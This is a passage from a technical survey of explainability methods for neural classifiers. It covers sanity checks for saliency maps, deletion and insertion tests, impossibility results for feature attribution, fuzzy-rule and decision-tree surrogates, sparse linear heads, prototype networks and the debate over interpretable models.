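The easiest check to run is the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. The user computes an attribution map for an image, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the two maps match, the map cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a large image classifier in 17 steps, starting at the output layer and working down, and did the same with smaller networks for digits and clothing. One of their measures of similarity was the correlation between the two maps' rankings of the pixels.

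The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, although these networks had learned nothing true about digits.

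The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps after several rounds of scrambling the weights. Both methods multiply by the input, which leaves black pixels blank whatever the weights are. But the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original maps, and with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

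Later work gave reasons to doubt both passes and failures on this test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail because of the task. If an image holds one digit on a black background, a random network's map may well mark the digit, as should a correct map of the trained network. They therefore built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed on this task.

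Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also explain that a good method may do badly because scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If the feature extractor does not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier head built on it can respond to the lake either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. In their comparison, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

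None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the network. If a map stays the same after the network is completely scrambled, on a suitable task, it is not evidence about what the network learned. Even if the map does change, it may still be wrong.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The next check is whether the pixels with high scores affect the output. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and runs the network after each step. If the map is right, the probability of the class should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a large area is good.

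For the neuron from the previous section, f(a, b) = max(0, 2a + b − 1) at a = b = 1, removing a first takes the output from 2 to 0, where it stays. Removing b first takes it from 2 to 1 and then to 0. If the whole sequence has length 1 and straight lines join the points, the areas are 0.5 and 1, so a should come first. Because the test uses only the order of the scores, it gives the same result for integrated gradients (4/3, 2/3) and Shapley values (1.5, 0.5), which both rank a first.

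The main difficulty, as with occlusion, is that something has to replace each deleted pixel, and the classifier's output may fall only because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on one network and over 2,000 photographs, changing only the replacement, such as zeros, averages, noise or shuffled pixels. The deletion test ranked the methods differently with each replacement.

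Even in a linear model, the attribution method that performs best depends on how the test alters the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient × input gives the best order. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's own value, so the plain gradient gives the best order. A researcher can therefore favour a method by choosing how to alter the pixels.

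The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but this was because 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues also found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information produced stranger images. They propose computing, for each network, a replacement image that leaves the network's last hidden layer close to zero, and report a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images.

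Another remedy is to remove the pixels from the training images too and retrain the network, so that it is used to images with missing pixels. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) objects that users often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different network, which may have learned to use whatever remains in the images after the deletion.

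A deletion or insertion score means little without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop diseases, uses the simplest one, which is to delete and insert pixels in random order. On insertion, its two attribution methods scored slightly better than random order (0.932 and 0.925, against 0.902). On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for random order, so deleting the pixels they ranked most important did less damage than deleting pixels at random. The study attributes this to signs of disease being spread over the whole leaf, so that enough of them remain when one region is gone. Random deletion may also do more damage simply because it leaves a speckled image.

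Researchers can now also build maps to do well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion scores directly, and evaluates its maps with two replacements because the scores depend on which is used. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion score and then examines the hidden layers. It points out that a high score shows the retained pixels are enough to produce the answer along one particular sequence of altered images. The network may still process those images differently from the original.

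Even a perfect deletion test would not show which features predict the class. Suppose a network detects a skin disease that makes a spot brighter, using photographs taken under lamps of varying strength. Its most accurate method may be to subtract the brightness of the surrounding skin from that of the spot. The surrounding skin then affects every output, so a faithful attribution map must mark it, even though its brightness has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A user who read the map as a list of symptoms would wrongly conclude that the brightness of the surrounding skin is one of them.

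### Planting the answer

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph, because the network may rely on the background. Researchers therefore make data in which only one feature can predict the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scenes carry no information about the shape, so any importance assigned to them is an error. *xaitimesynth* (2026) does the same for time series, adding a short signal to a background and recording the signal's position.

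In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) test attribution methods on inputs whose class follows from a logical formula built from "and" and "or". Every method they analysed missed some of the information needed for the classification in at least some formulas. This fits the small network p − 2q from earlier sections, where two inputs that both matter get scores of zero because their effects cancel.

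With planted data, the researcher knows what determines the label but has to assume that the network learned it. If the network predicts the label some other way, a map that accurately shows what the network used will look wrong.

Researchers had used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark, which happened to be more common in one class. Many took this well-known result as proof that attribution can expose shortcuts. To test it, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and trained three sets of networks. In the first set's training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did.

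The first set of networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on test photographs with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Yet all five attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three sets. If attribution revealed what a network had learned, the watermark should have received much more importance in the first set than in the others. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training. An edge filter with no access to any network gave a similar pattern.

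Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. In some cases, though, a map that marks the watermark may be faithful, because the watermark did affect the outputs of networks that had never seen one. Their AUC was 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the test set with the imbalance. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with faithful maps. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, which gave the bright watermark pixel values near zero. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but integrated gradients and one version of LRP now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

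The experiment covers one type of network, uses the methods' default settings, and discards the signs of the scores. Even so, it undermines the common inference that a network has learned a shortcut if the map marks the watermark, because the same map appears when there is no shortcut.

### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far concern particular methods and networks, but in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on a whole family of methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. These methods are complete, meaning their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

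The theorem concerns a common use of attributions, predicting how the output would change if a feature changed somewhat. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this last condition.

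Now take any two behaviours, say that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. A user sees only the attribution and guesses which is true. Let p be the chance of a correct guess for the rising model on which the user's rule does worst, and q the same for the falling models. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1,

whatever rule the user follows. Tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2 and does just as well.

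Suppose a classifier f has only one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's attribution score at f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between 0 and 1.

| Model | f(x) up to x = 0.5 | f(x) from x = 0.5 | Score, f(1) − f(0) | Output near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | rises |
| B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | falls |
| C | 1 − x | x | 0 | rises |

Models A and B have the same score, but raising the feature has opposite effects in the two models. Model C has a different score from A, even though they behave identically near x = 1. The general proof combines any score with any local behaviour by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it further away to produce the chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model depends on only one of them, that feature gets the same score as in the one-feature case.

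A feature can have a positive attribution score even if increasing it would not increase the classifier's output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output.

Attributions can still succeed in several cases despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores determine its behaviour. The gradient works for very small changes, as it does for all three models in the table. And p and q describe the worst model in a large class, which training might never produce. To find out whether attributions work better on ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature raised the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better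 on tables of measurements, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, so they don't show how well heatmaps work for larger regions.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the pessimistic conclusion to gradients on tabular data, but finds that what a user can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know about the model. A tiny wiggle in a function at one point can make the gradient there arbitrary without changing the function's values elsewhere. So if a user knows only that the function is differentiable, the gradient at one point does not narrow down the function's predictions on other data. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that it cannot change too fast. SHAP likewise becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth.

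### When methods disagree

A user who doubts one attribution method may try a second. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position.

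For photographs, how well methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, score single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either applied what amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

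Correct methods can disagree, as the two-input neuron showed. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts this and concludes that nobody should call a network's explanations stable after trying only one method. Stability also depends on the network. In the paper's tests, it varied by only 1.3% across methods for the DenseNet201 architecture but deteriorated by 17.3% for InceptionV3.

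*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement between attribution methods as a warning, but adds that methods that agree can all be wrong. For example, methods with the same baseline share its faults. Calm water is dark in radar images, so a black patch used as the baseline may look like a flood instead of missing data.

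### What a passing attribution supports

Suppose the heatmap that marks the optic disc in a retinal photograph passes every check. The map changes when the user scrambles the network's weights. Deleting the disc lowers the score faster than deleting random areas of the same size and shape, and this holds when the deleted pixels are replaced in several different ways. The method has also found planted features of similar size in similar images. The user may then conclude that this network's output for this photograph depends on something in the disc. If the result holds over many photographs, the user may conclude the same about the network in general.

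The user cannot tell from this whether a larger or paler disc would make the network more likely to output "male". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly, by changing the feature and running the network again. They calculate that if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a few well-chosen features better than thousands of pixels.

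The user also doesn't know yet whether men's and women's discs differ. The network might use the disc only to correct for the brightness of the photograph, as in the skin example. Another network might not use it at all. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks of different designs that predict how authentic people find an image. With one attribution method, different networks' maps of the same image had an average correlation near zero. A faithful map describes how one network does the task, so the user needs measurements made without the network to establish a difference in the retina itself.

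## Separating feature extraction from classification and making the classifier readable

An attribution map can pass every test in the previous section without showing how the marked evidence leads to the class. In *Explainability as a Method for Learning From Computers*, Klimo, Kopcan and Kralik (2023) propose splitting the network between the feature extractor and the classifier head and explaining each part differently. People have long experience with linear models and logical thinking, so a linear formula or a set of logical rules can explain the head. Klimo and colleagues regard interpreting the features as a creative scientific activity, much like ordinary research.

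The split makes the first task far smaller. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, but the head of the network this group used takes only 84 features. DenseNet121, a larger network, reduces a colour photograph of about 150,000 numbers to 1,024 features. The extractor can be as complicated as accuracy requires, because nobody tries to read it at this stage.

A readable classifier can replace the network's head and make the decisions itself, or it can sit beside the head and try to reproduce the decisions the network still makes. *DCNFIS* (2023) takes the first approach, using a classifier made of if-then rules in place of the last layers. Klimo and colleagues take the second approach.

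Explanations of the two parts do not automatically combine into an explanation of the whole, and Fioravanti et al. (2025) observe that with existing methods they often fail to. Suppose a rule uses five features and agrees with the head on 95% of pictures, and a user has found a name for each feature that fits on 95% of pictures. If the user applies the rule using these names, agreement with the network could be as low as 70%, because the rule and the five names could each fail on a different 5% of pictures.

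### The fuzzy-logic explainer

Klimo and Králik built the explainer whose agreement figures appeared in the first section. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the version Lotfi Zadeh introduced, "A and B" has the lower of the two statements' degrees of truth, "A or B" has the higher, and "not A" has 1 minus A's degree of truth.

For each picture, an attribution method first computes how important each of the M features was to the network's decision. These are the methods described earlier (saliency maps, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation), but applied to features instead of pixels. The explainer then scales the importance scores yᵢ so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

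ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

Next, it gives each feature one of three codes, using a margin Δ around the midpoint:

- cᵢ = 1 if ỹᵢ > 1/2 + Δ (the feature must be present)
- cᵢ = 0 if ỹᵢ < 1/2 − Δ (the feature must be absent)
- cᵢ = X otherwise (the feature is irrelevant)

The codes for all the features form a codeword. A condition with code 1 has the truth ỹᵢ, and a condition with code 0 has the truth 1 − ỹᵢ. The codeword as a whole joins its conditions with "and", so it is only as true as its least true condition:

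t(c) = min of the truths of all features whose code is not X

In this example, four features have scaled values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, and the margin is 1/6, which puts the thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3. These four belong to a longer list, because scaling always gives at least one feature exactly 0 and another exactly 1. We assume that the remaining features have the same codes in every codeword below and a truth of 1.

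| Scaled importance | Code | Condition | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Present | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Absent | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | X | None | – |
| 0.75 | 1 | Present | 0.75 |

The codeword is (1, 0, X, 1), and its truth is the smallest of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75, which is 0.75.

During training, the explainer computes a codeword for each picture and records the picture's class. Kopcan, whose doctoral thesis develops the method further, keeps a codeword only if it occurs more often in one class than in all the others combined. For a new picture, the explainer computes how true each stored codeword is and outputs the class of the truest one. The stored codewords of a class therefore work like one long rule, such as "the picture shows a shirt if the first codeword holds, or the second, or the third, and so on."

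This choice can go wrong because it favors codewords with many Xs over more specific ones. An extra condition can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose the explainer has stored (1, 0, X, 1) for "shirt" and (1, X, X, X) for "coat". The picture in the example matches the shirt's codeword exactly, with a truth of 0.75. But the coat's codeword has only one condition among these four features, with a truth of 0.9, so the explainer outputs "coat".

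Kopcan states a theorem that would rule this out. Under this theorem, only one codeword can have a truth above 1/2 + Δ, and rounding produces that codeword. The proof that the thesis cites covers only codes made up of 0s and 1s, and the theorem holds for those codes. Two such codewords must differ on at least one feature, and that feature's truth is ỹᵢ in one codeword and 1 − ỹᵢ in the other, so one of the two is at most 1/2. Once X is allowed, two codewords can differ without contradicting each other, as in the example, where both have truths above 2/3.

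Klimo and Králik tested the explainer on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. They trained ten networks on each dataset and averaged the results. The networks classified 99.61% of digits and 92.46% of clothing pictures correctly. Kopcan reports the explainer's accuracy.

| Input to the explainer | MNIST, agreement | MNIST, accuracy | FashionMNIST, agreement | FashionMNIST, accuracy |
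|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature values | 99.20% | 99.06% | 91.83% | 88.62% |
| Saliency maps | 99.47% | 99.10% | 98.33% | 91.28% |
| DeconvNet | 100% | 99.61% | 100% | 92.46% |
| Guided backpropagation | 99.79% | 99.42% | 99.59% | 92.25% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 98.35% | 97.99% | 93.38% | 86.96% |

On clothing, relevance propagation agreed with the network more often than raw features did but was right less often. The gap is small, and relevance propagation's results varied by about two points between training runs, but it shows that ranking methods by agreement can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

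### Importance scores that contain the answer

Klimo and Králik conclude that DeconvNet is the best way to turn features into truth values, if the result holds for other data and networks. But an attribution method like DeconvNet needs a class to explain, and the explainer uses the class the network chose, so the explainer's input already depends on the answer it has to reproduce.

The effect is easiest to see when the head is a single linear layer. Let the head have three features and two classes, with these scores:

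cat = 2g₁ − g₂ + 0.5g₃ + 1

dog = −g₁ + 2g₂ + 0.5g₃

The gradient of the cat score is (2, −1, 0.5) for every picture, because the weights never change. Scaling turns it into (1, 0, 0.5), which gives the codeword (1, 0, X). The codeword for "dog" is always (0, 1, X). The explainer can therefore agree with the network every time just by distinguishing two fixed codewords, which carry no information about the picture except the network's answer.

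The codeword can even contradict the picture. If the features are (0, 0, 8), the cat score is 5 and the dog score is 4, so the network classifies the picture as "cat". The codeword then marks the first feature as required, although its value is 0. If the gradient were computed for "dog" on the same picture, the explainer would output "dog".

Kopcan's results for DenseNet121, which has one linear layer after its extractor, fit this account closely. Kopcan tested the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With saliency maps or DeconvNet, the codewords of photographs in the same class matched in all 1,024 positions, and the explainer agreed with the network on 100% of photographs. With raw feature values, which do not depend on the chosen class, agreement was 40.24%.

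ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 also end in one linear layer, and their codewords were over 99.9% identical within a class. Yet Kopcan's figures imply that the explainer agreed with ResNet-50 on only about 34% of pictures at best, and with InceptionV3 on about 66%. Kopcan attributes such differences to how well each network extracts features, but InceptionV3 was the most accurate of the four networks tested. The minimum rule may be part of the cause, because a codeword that is constant within its class does not help if another class's codeword has more Xs.

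The networks for digits and clothing have several layers in the head, so their gradients vary from picture to picture and the argument is less direct. One of Kopcan's tests on digits suggests that the importance scores still identify the class almost by themselves. Kopcan widened the margin until only scaled values above 0.967 or below 0.033 counted. With relevance propagation, the codewords then had on average one feature that must be present and one that must be absent. These codewords showed little more than which features scored highest and lowest, but the explainer still agreed with the network on 99.06% of digits.

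Agreement with raw feature values is therefore more informative, because these values do not depend on the decision. It is still high for the two small collections, at 99.20% and 91.83%. For DenseNet121, it is 40.24%, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes but leaves most of the network's decisions unexplained.

*Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes a related approach. It learns a compact set of fuzzy rules from attribution values and reports that the rules keep the fidelity and accuracy of the original networks. If the attributions are for the predicted class, the high fidelity is again partly due to the rules' inputs already depending on the network's prediction.

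Klimo and Králik acknowledge that matching the network so closely also prevents the explainer from detecting the network's mistakes. To explain a decision, it picks the truest codeword from those stored for the class the network chose, so a wrong decision gets an explanation too. The method grew out of a design that could detect some errors. *Deep Neural Networks Classification via Binary Error-Detecting Output Codes* trained a network to output a codeword with built-in redundancy, as in data transmission, so that an invalid codeword signalled a possible error.

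### How many codewords there are and what they mean

Each feature has three possible codes, so M features allow 3ᴹ codewords, or about 10⁴⁰ for 84 features. Scaling excludes any codeword without at least one 1 and one 0, which leaves 3ᴹ − 2ᴹ⁺¹ + 1. For 50 features, Kopcan gives a figure of more than 42 million, but the correct number is about 7 × 10²³. (Kopcan's formula already fails for two features, where it gives zero, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible.)

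The explainer stores only codewords that occur in training, so the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST can produce at most 60,000 codewords. How many it needs depends on the input. If every picture in a class has the same codeword, ten are enough for ten digits, but they only label the network's answers. Codewords from raw features vary more. In the network VGG16, they matched within a class in only 72.54% of positions. A class may then need many codewords, and such a list is closer to a memory of past cases than to a rule a person could learn.

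Codewords can also be long. With DeconvNet on digits, a typical codeword required about 6 features to be present and 64 to be absent. With DenseNet121, it required about 11 to be present and 774 to be absent. When importance scores were used, widening the margin for DenseNet121 reduced these numbers to about 2 and 22, and agreement fell only to 99.12%. But with raw features, the same change lowered agreement from 40.24% to 27.57%.

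Even a short codeword specifies only that certain features, such as 71 and 2, must be present. Klimo and Králik admit that this breaks the link between the picture and the decision, which a heatmap over pixels preserves. They call their explanation a partial result that also needs an explanation of the features, which they leave to a separate study. Kopcan's thesis offers an interface for this purpose, where a user changes the value of a feature and a second network redraws the picture to match.

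### Rules and trees extracted from networks

Researchers were extracting rules from trained networks long before deep learning. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2024), Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues count 132 methods for turning what a trained model has learned into symbols that both people and computers can read.

The best-known early method is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995. It builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class, and trains it on the network's predictions instead of the true labels. Trees normally run short of data as they grow, because every question divides the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that match the answers along a branch and labeling them with the network. It adds the next question where the estimated gain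 in fidelity is largest.

A user can read each path through a tree as a rule. A path that tests feature 3 and then feature 8 might give the rule "if feature 3 is above 0.7 and feature 8 is below 0.2, the class is shirt". *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a confidence to each rule, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same class for cases that reach the end of the path. If the network classifies 45 of the 50 cases that reach the end of this path as shirts, the rule's confidence is 90%, though the tree as a whole may match the network more or less often.

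Kopcan compared trees with the fuzzy explainer on DenseNet121, a network that classified 71.2% of the images correctly. The table shows how often each one agreed with the network.

| Readable classifier | Importance scores | Raw features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy explainer | 100% | 40.24% |
| Decision tree, depth up to 786 | 74.54% | 63.42% |
| Decision tree, depth up to 512 | 10.92% | 51.13% |

Kopcan's conclusion that the fuzzy explainer is superior holds only for importance scores. With raw features, the deeper tree agreed with the network much more often. The deeper tree classified 53.07% of pictures correctly with importance scores and 45.15% with raw features, at least 18 percentage points below the network in both cases. A tree this deep is also unreadable in practice, since a single path may contain hundreds of questions.

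Later methods are designed to improve the tradeoff between fidelity and simplicity. Standard tree-building chooses one question at a time and never revises earlier choices. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that programs that search for the best possible tree of a given size can also fit a tree to a network's outputs instead of the true labels. The user can then set a depth limit and get the tree with the highest fidelity within it.

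A stricter approach requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original for every possible input. The same survey describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer for tree ensembles, which are models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Any such ensemble can be converted into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. But deciding whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Even the smallest tree that matches the ensemble exactly may also be too large to read.

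Another option is to explain the black box only near one case, as LIME does with a linear formula as the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the formula with a tree-like model trained as a neural network. The paper measures fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. On California house prices, R² rose from 0.297 with the linear formula to 0.960 with the neural tree. On a diabetes dataset, R² was 0.886 with the linear formula, 0.920 with the neural tree, and only 0.562 with an ordinary decision tree. How much a more flexible surrogate helps therefore depends heavily on the data, and even a good surrogate applies only near one case.

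A classifier with few rules is not necessarily simple either. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) translates fuzzy rules into ordinary rules with sharp boundaries that always give the same class as the fuzzy ones. In its example, three fuzzy rules become six ordinary ones, because where two fuzzy rules apply to some degree, the class depends on which applies more strongly. With N fuzzy rules, the number of ordinary rules can reach N × 2ᴺ⁻¹, or 5,120 for ten.

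On a dataset of vehicles, ten fuzzy rules became 1,024 when converted into ordinary rules, and they classified 55% of test cases correctly. A decision tree with 94 rules and RIPPER, an older rule-learning method that needed only 16, both classified 68% correctly. The fuzzy rules multiply the truth values of their conditions instead of taking the minimum, but Klimo and Králik's explainer has the same difficulty, because a user who reads one codeword cannot tell which class the classifier will choose without comparing that codeword with all the others.

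### Sparse linear layers on deep features

The last layer of many networks is already linear. For class k it computes the score

sₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢgᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, wₖᵢ its weight and bₖ a constant. The contribution of each feature is simply wₖᵢgᵢ(x), and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. None of the disagreements between attribution methods that come from a threshold arise here. What makes the layer hard to read is its size, since each class may draw on all of several thousand features.

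A sparse linear layer uses only a few. Engineers keep the extractor as it is, remove the old last layer, and train a new one with a penalty on the size of its weights:

minimise (classification error) + λ Σ |wₖᵢ|

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. In 2021, Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Madry developed a fast way to fit such sparse layers for large networks, using this penalty together with one on the squared weights. On ImageNet, a sparse layer lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from roughly 74% to 72%, although each class used only a small fraction of the 2,048 features.

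Norrenbrock and colleagues went further in 2025 with QPM, which represents each class by a small set of features, typically five. These all count equally, so the user has no weights to compare. Classes share features, and two similar classes may differ in only one or two of them. An optimisation program chooses the sets, and further training then adapts the extractor to them. This makes the head very easy to read, but because the extractor has changed, the user is studying a new network rather than the original.

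A linear layer can work well on deep features even if a linear formula would fail on the original inputs. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) illustrates this failure with data that follow y = x sin(x) plus noise. A neural network fit the data with an R² of 0.98, while a straight line scored about −0.01, slightly worse than always predicting the average. If a feature extractor supplied x sin(x), a linear layer would need only one weight, but the nonlinear computation would still happen inside the extractor, which users can't read.

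Eshbaugh's main experiment shows the risk of fitting a linear formula to a network's predictions instead of to the true data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear regression trained on the true costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions reproduced them with an R² of 0.92, but its R² for the true costs was only 0.67. A user who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better with the ordinary regression than with the surrogate.

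For such least-squares fits on the same data, the surrogate can be worse than plain regression only if it copies network errors that are linear in the inputs, such as a constant underestimate. With Eshbaugh's figures, these errors would make up 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. This share is unusually large, so the gap may be smaller for other networks. The comparison is still useful and takes little computation. Before trusting a surrogate as a description of the task, a user can train the same kind of readable model on the true labels and see whether it does better.

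A simple surrogate can also outperform the network it imitates. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in Californian areas with middle incomes and tested it on areas with the highest and lowest incomes. In the highest-income tenth, the linear surrogate made smaller errors than the network, although it had made larger ones within the training range. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed the reversal.

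### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with stored examples. The standard model is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* in 2019. Its extractor produces a feature vector for each region of the image, and the network learns a fixed number of prototypes per class, which are vectors of the same kind. Training repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of its class, so that a user can look at the corresponding patch.

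For a new image, ProtoPNet finds the region closest to each prototype and converts the distance d into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7. A linear layer sums the similarities into a score for each class. The explanation for "cardinal" might then be that one patch resembles the crest of a cardinal in the training set and another resembles its face.

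Chen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. The effect on accuracy depended on the extractor. With DenseNet121, ProtoPNet classified 80.2% of photographs correctly, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary network. With ResNet-152, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower, the largest drop they found, while with VGG19 it was more accurate than the ordinary network. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, likewise reports that adding prototype layers, or a memory of training examples, to an existing network can maintain or improve its performance.

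A prototype is more informative than the number 71 because it shows the user an example of the feature, but the user still has to interpret it. The model computes similarity from the distance between feature vectors, and people may judge similarity differently. A bird patch may match a prototype in colour, texture or shape, and the display does not show which. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression, which people hardly notice, could noticeably change ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

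Researchers can also use prototypes to explain a network that was not designed around them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for TabICL, a network that classifies the rows of a table with the help of labelled example rows. The proposed rule is that TabICL compares a row's features in a late layer with a prototype for each class. The study sets four tests for such a rule:

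- The strength of the rule's preference for each class must follow the network's closely, with a correlation of at least 0.85.
- Its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's.
- Its agreement with the network, corrected for chance, must be at least 0.8.
- It must still match the network after an intervention that keeps only what the rule mentions.

The intervention replaces the features in the final layer with their class averages. If TabICL relied on other details of these features, its outputs should no longer match the rule. The prototype rule passes all four tests for three versions of TabICL. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone, because a rule that happened to give the same answers could fail the last test.

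### Readable by design or explained afterwards

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind ProtoPNet, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation made afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, a user does not know whether a particular decision is one of them. Even when its answers match the black box's, it may use entirely different features.

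Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret, to do this. A list of three rules is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Rudin argues that when many models predict about equally well, as often happens, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

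The usual reply appeals to accuracy, which is also why Klimo and Králik keep the black box. Ciatto and colleagues cite experts who have observed that more readable models tend to predict less well, and they present extraction after training as a way around this trade-off. Another reply, from Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring in 2025, is that an explanation need not replicate a medical system's internal reasoning to be useful. It can still help clinicians understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions.

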